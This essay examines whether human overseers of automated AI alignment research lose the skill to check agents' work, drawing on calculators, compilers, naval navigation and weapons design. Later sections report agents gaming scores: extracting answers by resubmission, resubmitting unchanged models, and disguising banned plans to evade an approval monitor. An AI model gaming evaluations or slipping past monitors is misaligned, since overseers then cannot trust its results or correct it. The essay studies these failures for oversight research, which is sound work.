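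Other employees saw the change as an improvement. Some welcomed the chance to think at a higher level, and one had realised that they enjoyed the result of writing code, not the writing itself. Engineers also said they now worked confidently in areas they would once have been scared to touch. Working in more areas may not make them better overseers, though. A back-end engineer who built a complex interface with Claude admitted they couldn't have done it alone, and someone in that position may not be able to tell whether the result has hidden faults.

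Staff managed the risk differently. One used Claude only where they still fully understood what it was doing, which keeps an engineer able to check the work. Another compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now follow on their daily commute, trusting that it has considered all the options. Relying on the tool to be right may be reasonable for a commute, but it isn't for a safety result.

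Some employees also said they had fewer chances to mentor or work with colleagues, because people now took their questions to Claude first. If researchers talk to one another less, they lose some of the contact that Collins and Evans think keeps people fluent, in addition to losing hands-on practice.

These are opinions, and people may be poor judges of their own skills. Anthropic points out that METR found experienced developers overestimating how much AI sped them up. Employees who feel rusty may still check code well, and others may have declined without noticing. The survey was also done when Anthropic's best models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, before most of the automation the company has since reported.

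### Lost skill or lost attention?

Reviewers may miss more errors because they have lost skill, have less time, or have stopped looking closely. Regular practice would help only with lost skill, and it would take hours that a busy reviewer doesn't have.

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap could grow because people lose hands-on understanding, but it could also grow because companies employ fewer researchers, time pressure makes people careless, or AI-produced research is harder to understand. Companies with enough skilled people might still skip oversight to save money. Agents could also widen the gap by producing far more work to review, even if reviewers stay as good as they are now. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how much each of these factors matters.

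Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in practice, though in open-source projects rather than inside AI companies. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. Programmers on these projects submit each change for others to review and comment on. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with traces of AI authorship as they had written on code in early 2024. On changes without such traces, they were writing 46% as many, although the share of these changes that at least one other person had reviewed stayed at about 80%.

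Bodkin and colleagues say the fall in comments per line suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but growth in the amount of code could explain most of it. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of the earlier level (1 / 2.83), which is close to what happened. The comparison is rough, because the growth figure covers 337 regular contributors and the comments cover a much larger group. But it shows that comments per line could have fallen this far without any reviewer losing skill.

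The fall may not even mean that review got worse. AI-written code may be longer without containing more worth discussing, and the line counts include automatically generated files. AI reviewers may also have raised the obvious points before a person looked. To find out whether people were missing more errors, Bodkin and colleagues would have needed to count the ones that got through review.

The only evidence from inside the companies is remarks by individuals. In the statement that Bodkin and colleagues quote, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam complained of a loss of both ability and will. Practice might restore the ability, but a researcher who no longer wants to look at the code could still be able to understand it. Selsam added that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said they had no choice but to ask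 a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. Roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

If reviewers are not paying attention, a company can give them less to review or hold them accountable for what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them, and expect comprehension audits to have a similar effect. These measures would not help a reviewer who looks carefully at a flawed experiment and can't see what is wrong with it.

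The two problems can make each other worse. A reviewer who skims for a year gets little practice at finding subtle errors and may lose the skill. A highly skilled reviewer may also need less time for each study, in which case faster reviews would make up for some of the hours spent on practice.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents for long periods gradually lose the abilities the work requires. Someone who has to approve one action after another stops reading closely. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

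Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they haven't shown that it is happening. Developers train AI systems partly on what people approve of. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next round of review harder. Bowkis and colleagues' concern that agents learn to avoid only the errors reviewers catch would then become more serious, because reviewers would catch fewer of them.

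Their remedies for skill loss and fatigue are separate. People would keep their skills by regularly doing the underlying task without AI, and avoid fatigue by taking enforced breaks and sharing long or high-stakes work across shifts. Alternating between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task might do both. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in agents' output and, when a reviewer misses one, giving them a break, a different task or more training. To choose well among these, an employer would need to know why the reviewer missed the error. One way to find out would be to let the reviewer rest, then give them a similar error and plenty of time. If they found it, they had probably been tired or rushed before, and if they missed it again, they may need practice.

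Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances in alignment that would make human oversight obsolete, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on to produce them if the people giving the ratings are getting worse at judging. In alignment research, people who expect better alignment to replace oversight are also reasoning in a circle, because overseers are there to find out whether the methods for aligning AI systems work.

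Others think the answer is better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what agents did. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and recommend some tools. But people often don't read explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can lead them to a wrong conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues add that no interface can make up for long hours or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

The objection most relevant to practice regimes is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did when they learnt how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. They also think that AI is improving too fast for people to adapt in time. The difference between search engines and agents weakens the objection less when the overseer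 is reviewing a finished study, because the overseer can stop, reread and ask for another experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that people are already declining is also thin. It includes workers' own reports and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Brain connectivity during writing doesn't measure how well someone can judge an essay afterwards, let alone an experiment. Mitchell and colleagues have good reasons to expect reviewers to tire and skim, but much less evidence that experienced people lose the ability to check, which is the problem regular practice would address.

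## Which skills have lapsed without harm, and is alignment research like them?

Nobody has followed alignment researchers for years after they stopped running experiments, but people gave up some other skills long ago, and we can see the effects. Most adults now use a calculator for long division, and few programmers write assembly language. Opponents of practice regimes argue that the ability to do alignment research could lapse just as harmlessly. Whether they are right depends on why those earlier lapses did so little damage. Not every lapse went well. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars and later reinstated the training.

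### Hand calculation

Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. In most school years, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons became better at paper-and-pencil arithmetic than pupils who didn't. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found that pupils improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests didn't allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use hadn't held pupils back.

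Most of these pupils were still learning arithmetic in the usual way, so the studies don't show what would happen to people who never learnt it. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz came closer to testing this at Vanderbilt University, which described their experiment in *Calculators okay in math class, if students know the facts first* (2008). Third graders spent a class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out each answer before checking it on a calculator, and others read the answers off the calculator. On a later test, pupils who knew few multiplication facts did worse if they had read off the answers, but the method made no difference to those who already knew some. During the lesson, the pupils who read off the answers had got through more problems with fewer errors, so a teacher watching might have thought they were learning more.

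University students learnt arithmetic years ago, which makes them more like experienced researchers. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that sometimes showed wrong answers. They counted a student as suspicious for retyping the whole sum or entering the right answer despite the calculator. The wrong answers were 15% too high in the first experiment and 120% too high in the second, which also included two errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic.

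| Experiment | Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Calculator users who became suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| First | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| Second | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| Second | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| Second | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
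| Second | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Students with a better general grasp of numbers were more likely to notice the calculator's errors. In a third experiment, students could win a gift card for doing well. They scored higher on the ordinary maths questions than the earlier students, but were no more suspicious of the calculator. This suggests that a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge can't make up for it by trying harder. But LaCour and colleagues measured how much the students knew, not how recently they had done sums by hand. Their results support teaching people a skill before they rely on a tool, but provide little evidence about whether people need to keep practising it afterwards.

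Outside the laboratory, calculators almost never give wrong answers, so people rarely need to catch an error. More often, people enter the wrong calculation. In the second experiment, students also had to simplify −5.25². The answer is negative because the minus sign applies after the squaring, but only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most students squared 5.25 correctly and then misapplied the sign. Similarly, an agent can run an experiment without mistakes that doesn't answer the question.

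### Trusting a compiler

A compiler is a program that translates code from a high-level language into the processor's instructions. Most programmers couldn't write one or produce its output by hand in any reasonable time. They can still check whether it works, because the rules of the language specify what each program should do. A programmer can compile and run a program that adds a column of numbers, then compare the total with the correct one. Developers can also compile the same program with two separately written compilers and compare the results without reading any assembly language. If the results differ, at least one compiler probably has a fault.

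Programmers also trust compilers because so many other people have used them. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie points out that technologies tend to improve as more people adopt them, because developers gain experience and put more work into them. He quotes a passage saying that software usually works badly until people have used it and it has "failed repeatedly, in real applications". Widely used compilers have been through this, and when one user finds a fault, the developers can fix it for everyone. Translating the language also changes little from year to year.

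Trust in agents doing alignment research doesn't build up the way trust in a compiler does. A company may replace the underlying model within months, and each study asks a new question, so ten sound studies are only limited evidence that the eleventh is sound. Compiler users also have a definition of the right output, but an overseer has no such definition when judging whether a benchmark measures deception.

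Even a compiler can be untrustworthy in a way its users would struggle to notice. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that someone could alter a compiler to secretly add a back door to other programs. The altered compiler would also insert the malicious code into new versions of itself, so anyone reading the source code would find nothing wrong. Developers can expose this kind of tampering with a second compiler they have reason to trust. Using one AI agent to check another wouldn't offer the same protection if both ran on the same model, because they might share the same fault.

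Compiler developers, security researchers and some others still write assembly language, and most programmers rely on their work. The example therefore shows that most people in a field can safely give up a skill while some specialists keep it, but it doesn't show that everyone can.

### Why the Navy went back to the stars

In celestial navigation, a sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon, then works out the ship's position from tables. The US Naval Academy taught the method for more than a century. It cut the full course in 1998, three years after the satellite system GPS became able to locate a ship to within feet, as the Associated Press reported in *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says that officer training programmes at civilian universities stopped teaching the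 subject in 2000 and that the academy dropped its remaining lessons in 2006. Training in the fleet also ended in 2006.

The Navy began to reverse the decision in 2011, when it restored training for ships' navigators. The academy resumed teaching the subject in the summer of 2015, at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations. The Associated Press attributed the change to the growing threat of cyberattacks. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped run the academy's navigation department, said the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup." Arneson adds that a ship could also lose GPS through electrical failures, satellite malfunctions or worn-out equipment, which are more likely than an attack.

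Neither report mentions an accident caused by the missing training. Rogers spent two weeks studying the stars in 2004 before he joined a cruiser as its navigator, and he never needed a sextant. The Navy restored the training in case ships lose GPS, and nobody knows yet whether sailors will need the skill.

Celestial navigation is also far less accurate than GPS. A skilled navigator can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles. But an inaccurate method can still catch a large error if it doesn't depend on the main system. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. According to MacKenzie, flight data released later suggest that the crew had left the autopilot connected to the compass instead of the navigation system, and hadn't noticed. Even a much rougher estimate of the aircraft's position could have revealed the mistake. Human judgement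 might similarly help check agents that do better research than any human, as long as people don't rely on those agents for their view of the results.

The Navy didn't need every officer to reach the same standard. At the academy, the new training was three hours of theory within a longer navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, reported that students didn't learn to use a sextant. The Navy's school for surface warfare officers gave 26 hours, including practice with the instrument. Three hours might make an officer aware of celestial navigation, but it wouldn't enable them to navigate that way if GPS failed. A short course in running experiments could likewise leave a laboratory's overseers aware of the methods but unable to use them.

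The Navy also had help in rebuilding the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials. Textbooks and tables were still available, and the method had hardly changed. Even so, the Navy took several years to restore the skill. The class of 2017 was the first in many years to graduate from the Naval Academy with any training in it, and in 2015 the Navy was still preparing the course for enlisted sailors. A private foundation that had tried to keep experienced navigators in touch had closed in 2002, and its founder said the navigators had "all passed away."

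The U.S. Naval Institute describes a similar reversal at the Coast Guard Academy, which dropped the subject from 2005 to 2008 and later brought it back.

### Designing weapons without testing them

Until the United States stopped full-scale nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons designers could check their predictions by exploding a weapon underground. Since then they have relied on computer simulations, smaller experiments and data from old tests.

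In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They say that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", because anyone who wanted to build them again would have to rediscover part of the method and couldn't just follow the old documents.

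Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the first atomic bomb. In The Independent, they describe how Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. So knowing the physics wasn't enough to build a bomb, though some of the missing knowledge may have been the kind that engineers could write down.

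Soviet espionage is another test of how much people can learn from documents. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier what was meant to be a complete description of the bomb, with a detailed diagram. The Soviet Union tested its own version in August 1949, but it also had to produce plutonium during those four years, so we can't tell from the delay how much time it lost to gaps in the description.

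Today's designers are more like overseers who have to make an overall safety assessment, because they must judge whether an ageing weapon would still work although nobody can test the whole device. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories trying to train a new generation in these conditions. Even replacing the epoxy glue in an old weapon could frighten a design team, because its members weren't sure the weapon would still work. They also had to use modern physics to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s. Someone who had taken weapons through full tests might be better at telling which small changes matter, but nobody can check this without testing the weapons again.

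The United States now pays nuclear weapons designers to exercise their skills. Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016. Under the programme, weapons laboratories practise designing, building and certifying weapons, and pass on direct experience to younger staff. *Chapter 602*, the part of the US Code on the nuclear stockpile, also permanently requires the annual plan for maintaining the weapons to cover the stockpile's responsiveness, along with staffing and readiness to resume tests.

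This is probably the closest parallel to a practice regime for overseers, because it is meant to keep experts capable of work that their employer doesn't currently need them to finish. It is weaker evidence that practice works, because officials can count the designs produced and the people trained, but without full-scale tests they can't easily tell whether those people judge ageing weapons better than colleagues who skipped the exercises. The laboratories also benefit from the money, so their support for the idea is limited evidence of its value.

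Designers now get practice from ordinary work too. The Department of Energy says its budget request for fiscal 2027 supports seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. If those programmes exercise most of the same skills, special exercises may add little. An alignment laboratory has a harder problem, because agents would do the ordinary work.

### When a lapse is harmless

These cases suggest five conditions under which people can stop practising a skill without much harm:

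1. They can test the tool's answers without relying on the tool.
2. Errors show up quickly, before they do serious damage.
3. The task stays stable, so that a good record remains informative.
4. People can relearn the skill in time if they need it.
5. Checking the tool's work doesn't draw on the skill.

A lapse can be harmless without meeting all five conditions. People who have lost their feel for numbers are worse at spotting a calculator's errors, which fails the fifth condition, but this rarely matters because calculators easily meet the first three. A GPS failure on a ship is usually obvious, but the crew couldn't relearn celestial navigation quickly enough in an emergency. Weapons designers can't fully test a weapon and may not discover an error until someone uses it, so they have much more reason to keep practising.

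Errors also have to show up early enough for someone to act. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi missile, and the missile killed 28 soldiers. MacKenzie says investigators traced the failure to an error of 0.0001% in how the software represented time. The error had already been found and corrected software was on its way, but it arrived a day too late.

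### Which parts of alignment research pass?

Alignment research includes several kinds of work, and they don't all meet the conditions equally well. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Part of the work | Independent test | Errors show quickly | Stable task | Skill relearnable in time | Checking possible without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running routine code | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Probably | Mostly |
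| Searching for methods that raise a sound benchmark score | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Probably | Mostly |
| Designing experiments and choosing comparisons | Partly | Often not | No | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Interpreting results | Partly | Often not | No | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Making an overall safety assessment | No | No | No | Uncertain | Probably not |

Routine code is the part of alignment research most like assembly language. Software can run it, compare its output with known answers and repeat the whole experiment. Agents already do this work well, as they showed by doing all the engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Overseers could probably stop writing such code by hand without much harm.

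The search for better methods also meets most of the conditions when a sound benchmark exists. In the study by Chen and colleagues, scores came back quickly, and a person who couldn't have invented the winning method could still see that it scored higher. This holds only while the benchmark stays sound, and someone has to notice when it no longer measures what it should.

Experimental design is less like the skills that have lapsed without harm, mainly because there is no answer key to check it against. If an agent picks a weak baseline, another research group might not discover the problem until months later, when the company may already have used the result to train its next model.

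Interpreting results has the same difficulty. In the second and third experiments by LaCour and colleagues, students were more likely to notice an error when the question described a familiar situation, such as a grandmother aged 114, than when they just saw the number. Hands-on experience may similarly make a suspicious result stand out to an overseer. But most people can recognise an impossible age without recent training, so the experiments only weakly support regular practice.

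In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner and shot it down, while another American ship, the *Sides*, identified it correctly. MacKenzie cites Gene Rochlin, who contrasted the two to argue that computerisation changes how people relate to their equipment. Crews who once pieced together the incoming data themselves may lose the understanding this gave them. One comparison between two crews can't separate the effect of automation from stress or bad luck, but the concern still applies to an overseer who receives a polished report and never works through the raw results.

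Assessing a system's overall safety is most clearly unlike the skills that have lapsed without harm, because people can't safely deploy a dangerous system to check the assessment. Weapons designers face a similar problem, but they have decades of data from test explosions, and nobody has comparable data on AI systems far more capable than today's. Practice can't guarantee a reliable assessment either, because an overseer might run experiments every week and still have no experience of the failure that matters.

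Alignment research keeps changing, which is a reason not to let the skill lapse, but this also limits what practice can do. A researcher who keeps repeating old exercises will fall behind, just like one who has stopped practising. Alignment researchers would have to practise on current models and methods, which takes more resources than the fixed drills sailors can use to practise navigating by the stars.

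Whether overseers could relearn the skill in time depends on how much warning they get. An experienced researcher might recover it after a few weeks of running experiments. But if a company discovered that its agents had been misreporting their research, it would suddenly need many people who could judge months of past work without those agents, and it might have to decide within days whether to keep using a model. The Navy took years to bring back a well-documented skill that another academy had never stopped teaching. A laboratory could prepare by keeping a group in practice and records that people can understand, or it could agree to pause until enough people had relearnt the work.

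### The lapses people remember

Calculators and compilers come to mind easily because both turned out well. They may be unrepresentative, partly because people are more willing to give up a skill when losing it seems safe, and often keep practising when losing it looks dangerous, as the weapons laboratories do. Harmless cases will therefore make up a larger share of the skills people have abandoned than of the skills they could have abandoned.

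MacKenzie warns against explaining a technology's success by assuming that it was better from the start, since it may have become better because people adopted it. Compilers seem obviously trustworthy in hindsight, after decades in which programmers found and reported their faults. Early users had less reason to trust them, and overseers of automated alignment research are in the same position as those early users.

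A tool's good record may also depend on people having distrusted it. MacKenzie estimated that computer-related accidents had killed no more than about 2,000 people worldwide by the end of 1992, a small number for a technology with so many faults. He thought this was almost certainly because engineers had been cautious, limiting what computers controlled and adding backups, so it would be a mistake to use that record to argue for removing the backups. He also complained that no official body was systematically collecting data on such accidents across industries, and he expected that there had been many more near misses. The harm from a lost skill is even harder to count when it consists of errors that nobody noticed.

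Supporters of practice can choose their examples selectively too. The end of the Naval Academy's old course drew more than a dozen letters to a naval magazine and a New York Times editorial that called it "a melancholy surprise". Some objectors simply felt that a real sailor should know the stars. People can miss a skill for reasons unrelated to safety, and alignment researchers who enjoy running experiments may overestimate how much their employers need them to keep doing so.

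## Can AI reviewers, formal proofs or measured scores take the place of human skill?

Most programmers could stop writing assembly language because they had other ways to tell whether a compiler worked. Overseers could likewise stop doing alignment research themselves if something other than a skilled person could check it. The main candidates are benchmark scores, formal proofs that a computer can verify, and AI systems that help people find mistakes.

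### Scores for ten faults

Chen and colleagues had agents try to train ten faults out of small models, and a program scored each attempt. The table shows how much of the possible improvement the best method achieved on each fault's benchmarks.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
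| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
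| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these scores, so a high score could just mean that they had learnt to do well on particular tests. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 hold conversations of up to five turns with the trained models and invent new situations that might bring out the fault. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

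Another trial was closer to what a company would do in practice. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities scored zero. On three of the seven faults the researchers worked on, no human idea scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger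 ideas.

### People decide what counts as success

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human," decides whether a fix works. Their revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), refers only to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The new wording is more accurate, because fallible people specified the benchmarks. They chose the ten faults, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark, and decided how much damage to a model's general abilities to tolerate.

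Their test for such damage shows why people still have to interpret scores. A method failed only if the model did worse on one of three ability benchmarks by more than chance could easily explain. The benchmark for following instructions had only 200 questions, so the score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for a method to fail. Scores on this benchmark fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops might be due to chance, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the probability of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test only rules out a collapse. Someone who looked only at the passes would have thought the models were unharmed. Recognizing the pattern in the drops takes some knowledge of statistics, but not recent experience of training models.

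After the runs, AI monitors searched the agents' work for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the AI system that approved proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. The agents and the monitor that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots, and the number of cases it missed is unknown.

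Scores don't help with a fault that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that some faults lack benchmarks because they are too new, or too minor in today's models, and that these faults could become dangerous in more capable models.

### How agents gamed a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that also had a clear score: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

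(trained model − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on the correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the trained model gets 75%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97, a near-complete solution by that measure, within five days and at a cost of about $18,000. When the researchers tried another of the agents' high-scoring methods on Anthropic's production system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough, and they warn that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them.

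The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of learning from the weak model as intended. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one test answer at a time and resubmitting. If the score went up, the new answer was right.

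None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had put a lot of work into making the tests hard to game. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions from the same field didn't always expose the problem, because they contained some of the patterns the agents had exploited. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

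People noticed this gaming, which was easier because they had built the tests themselves and knew what an honest solution should look like. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another automated system, where the agent never questioned the metric it was optimising, partly because its designers let it change only the training settings. People who checked its work between runs spotted the problem early. Other AI agents did well at reviewing the code. One of them fixed 14 hidden bugs on its first use, including a bug that would have run an eight-processor job on a single processor for more than ten hours.

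Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. If so, overseers will spend less time inventing methods and more time working out how a score could mislead them. They can learn this by running experiments by hand, but they may learn it faster by studying the tricks agents have already used.

### What a proof checker guarantees

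A formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee than a score. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so people can accept one from an AI system they don't trust.

The Kepler conjecture shows how valuable formal proofs can be. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. A leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, gave it to 12 referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but couldn't check all of it. The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales and his colleagues spent years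 rewriting it in a form that a computer could check, and finished in 2014. More practice would hardly have helped the referees, who were already skilled mathematicians and needed a different way to check the proof.

People still have to do some of the checking. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a proof may rely on extra axioms, or may contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Both are easy to look for, but it is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its title claims.

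Suppose someone wants to prove that a shop never makes a loss, and writes this in Lean as "revenue minus cost is at least zero". If they declare both amounts to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean replaces any negative result with zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will then accept a proof of the statement even for a shop that loses money. To notice the mistake, a person has to understand the statement but not the proof.

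### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

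OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also corrected or clarified 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

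By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly worried about those without a Lean version. Human experts have struggled to check these, partly because some of the manuscripts are badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

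Even a result with a Lean proof can need further checking. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and published a written proof along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example where the written proof states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The Lean version therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

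OpenAI arranged more expert review for some of its next results. In late October it announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly computers can solve certain problems. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists agreed to check it even though a Lean version existed. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Neither found the disproof, but few people are better placed to judge whether it disproves the right statement. This suggests that a reviewer needs to know the field well but may not need to be able to produce the result under review. Five physicists are holding back another OpenAI proof, 1,147 pages long, until they are convinced it is correct.

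Formal proof is harder to use in alignment research. Researchers could prove that a program calculates the rate of deceptive answers correctly, or that an agent can't open the file containing the test questions. But they have no agreed mathematical definition of deception, so they can't yet prove that a model never deceives anyone. Choosing a definition would be the kind of fuzzy task that people find hard to judge.

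### Critique and debate

AI systems can also help human judges instead of replacing them. In critique, one system produces a piece of work and another, the critic, lists possible flaws in it. The judge checks each flaw and then decides whether to accept the work. Developers can reward the critic for flaws that the judge confirms, so that it learns to find more of them. The judge no longer has to search the whole work for flaws alone, which is often the hardest part.

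*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked with it.

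Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a more elaborate method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and take turns attacking weak steps in each other's case, until they disagree about something small enough for a human judge to check. The judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If both systems argued perfectly, a judge who could check only simple steps could in theory settle a class of questions that computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

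In the first test of the idea, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right about 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

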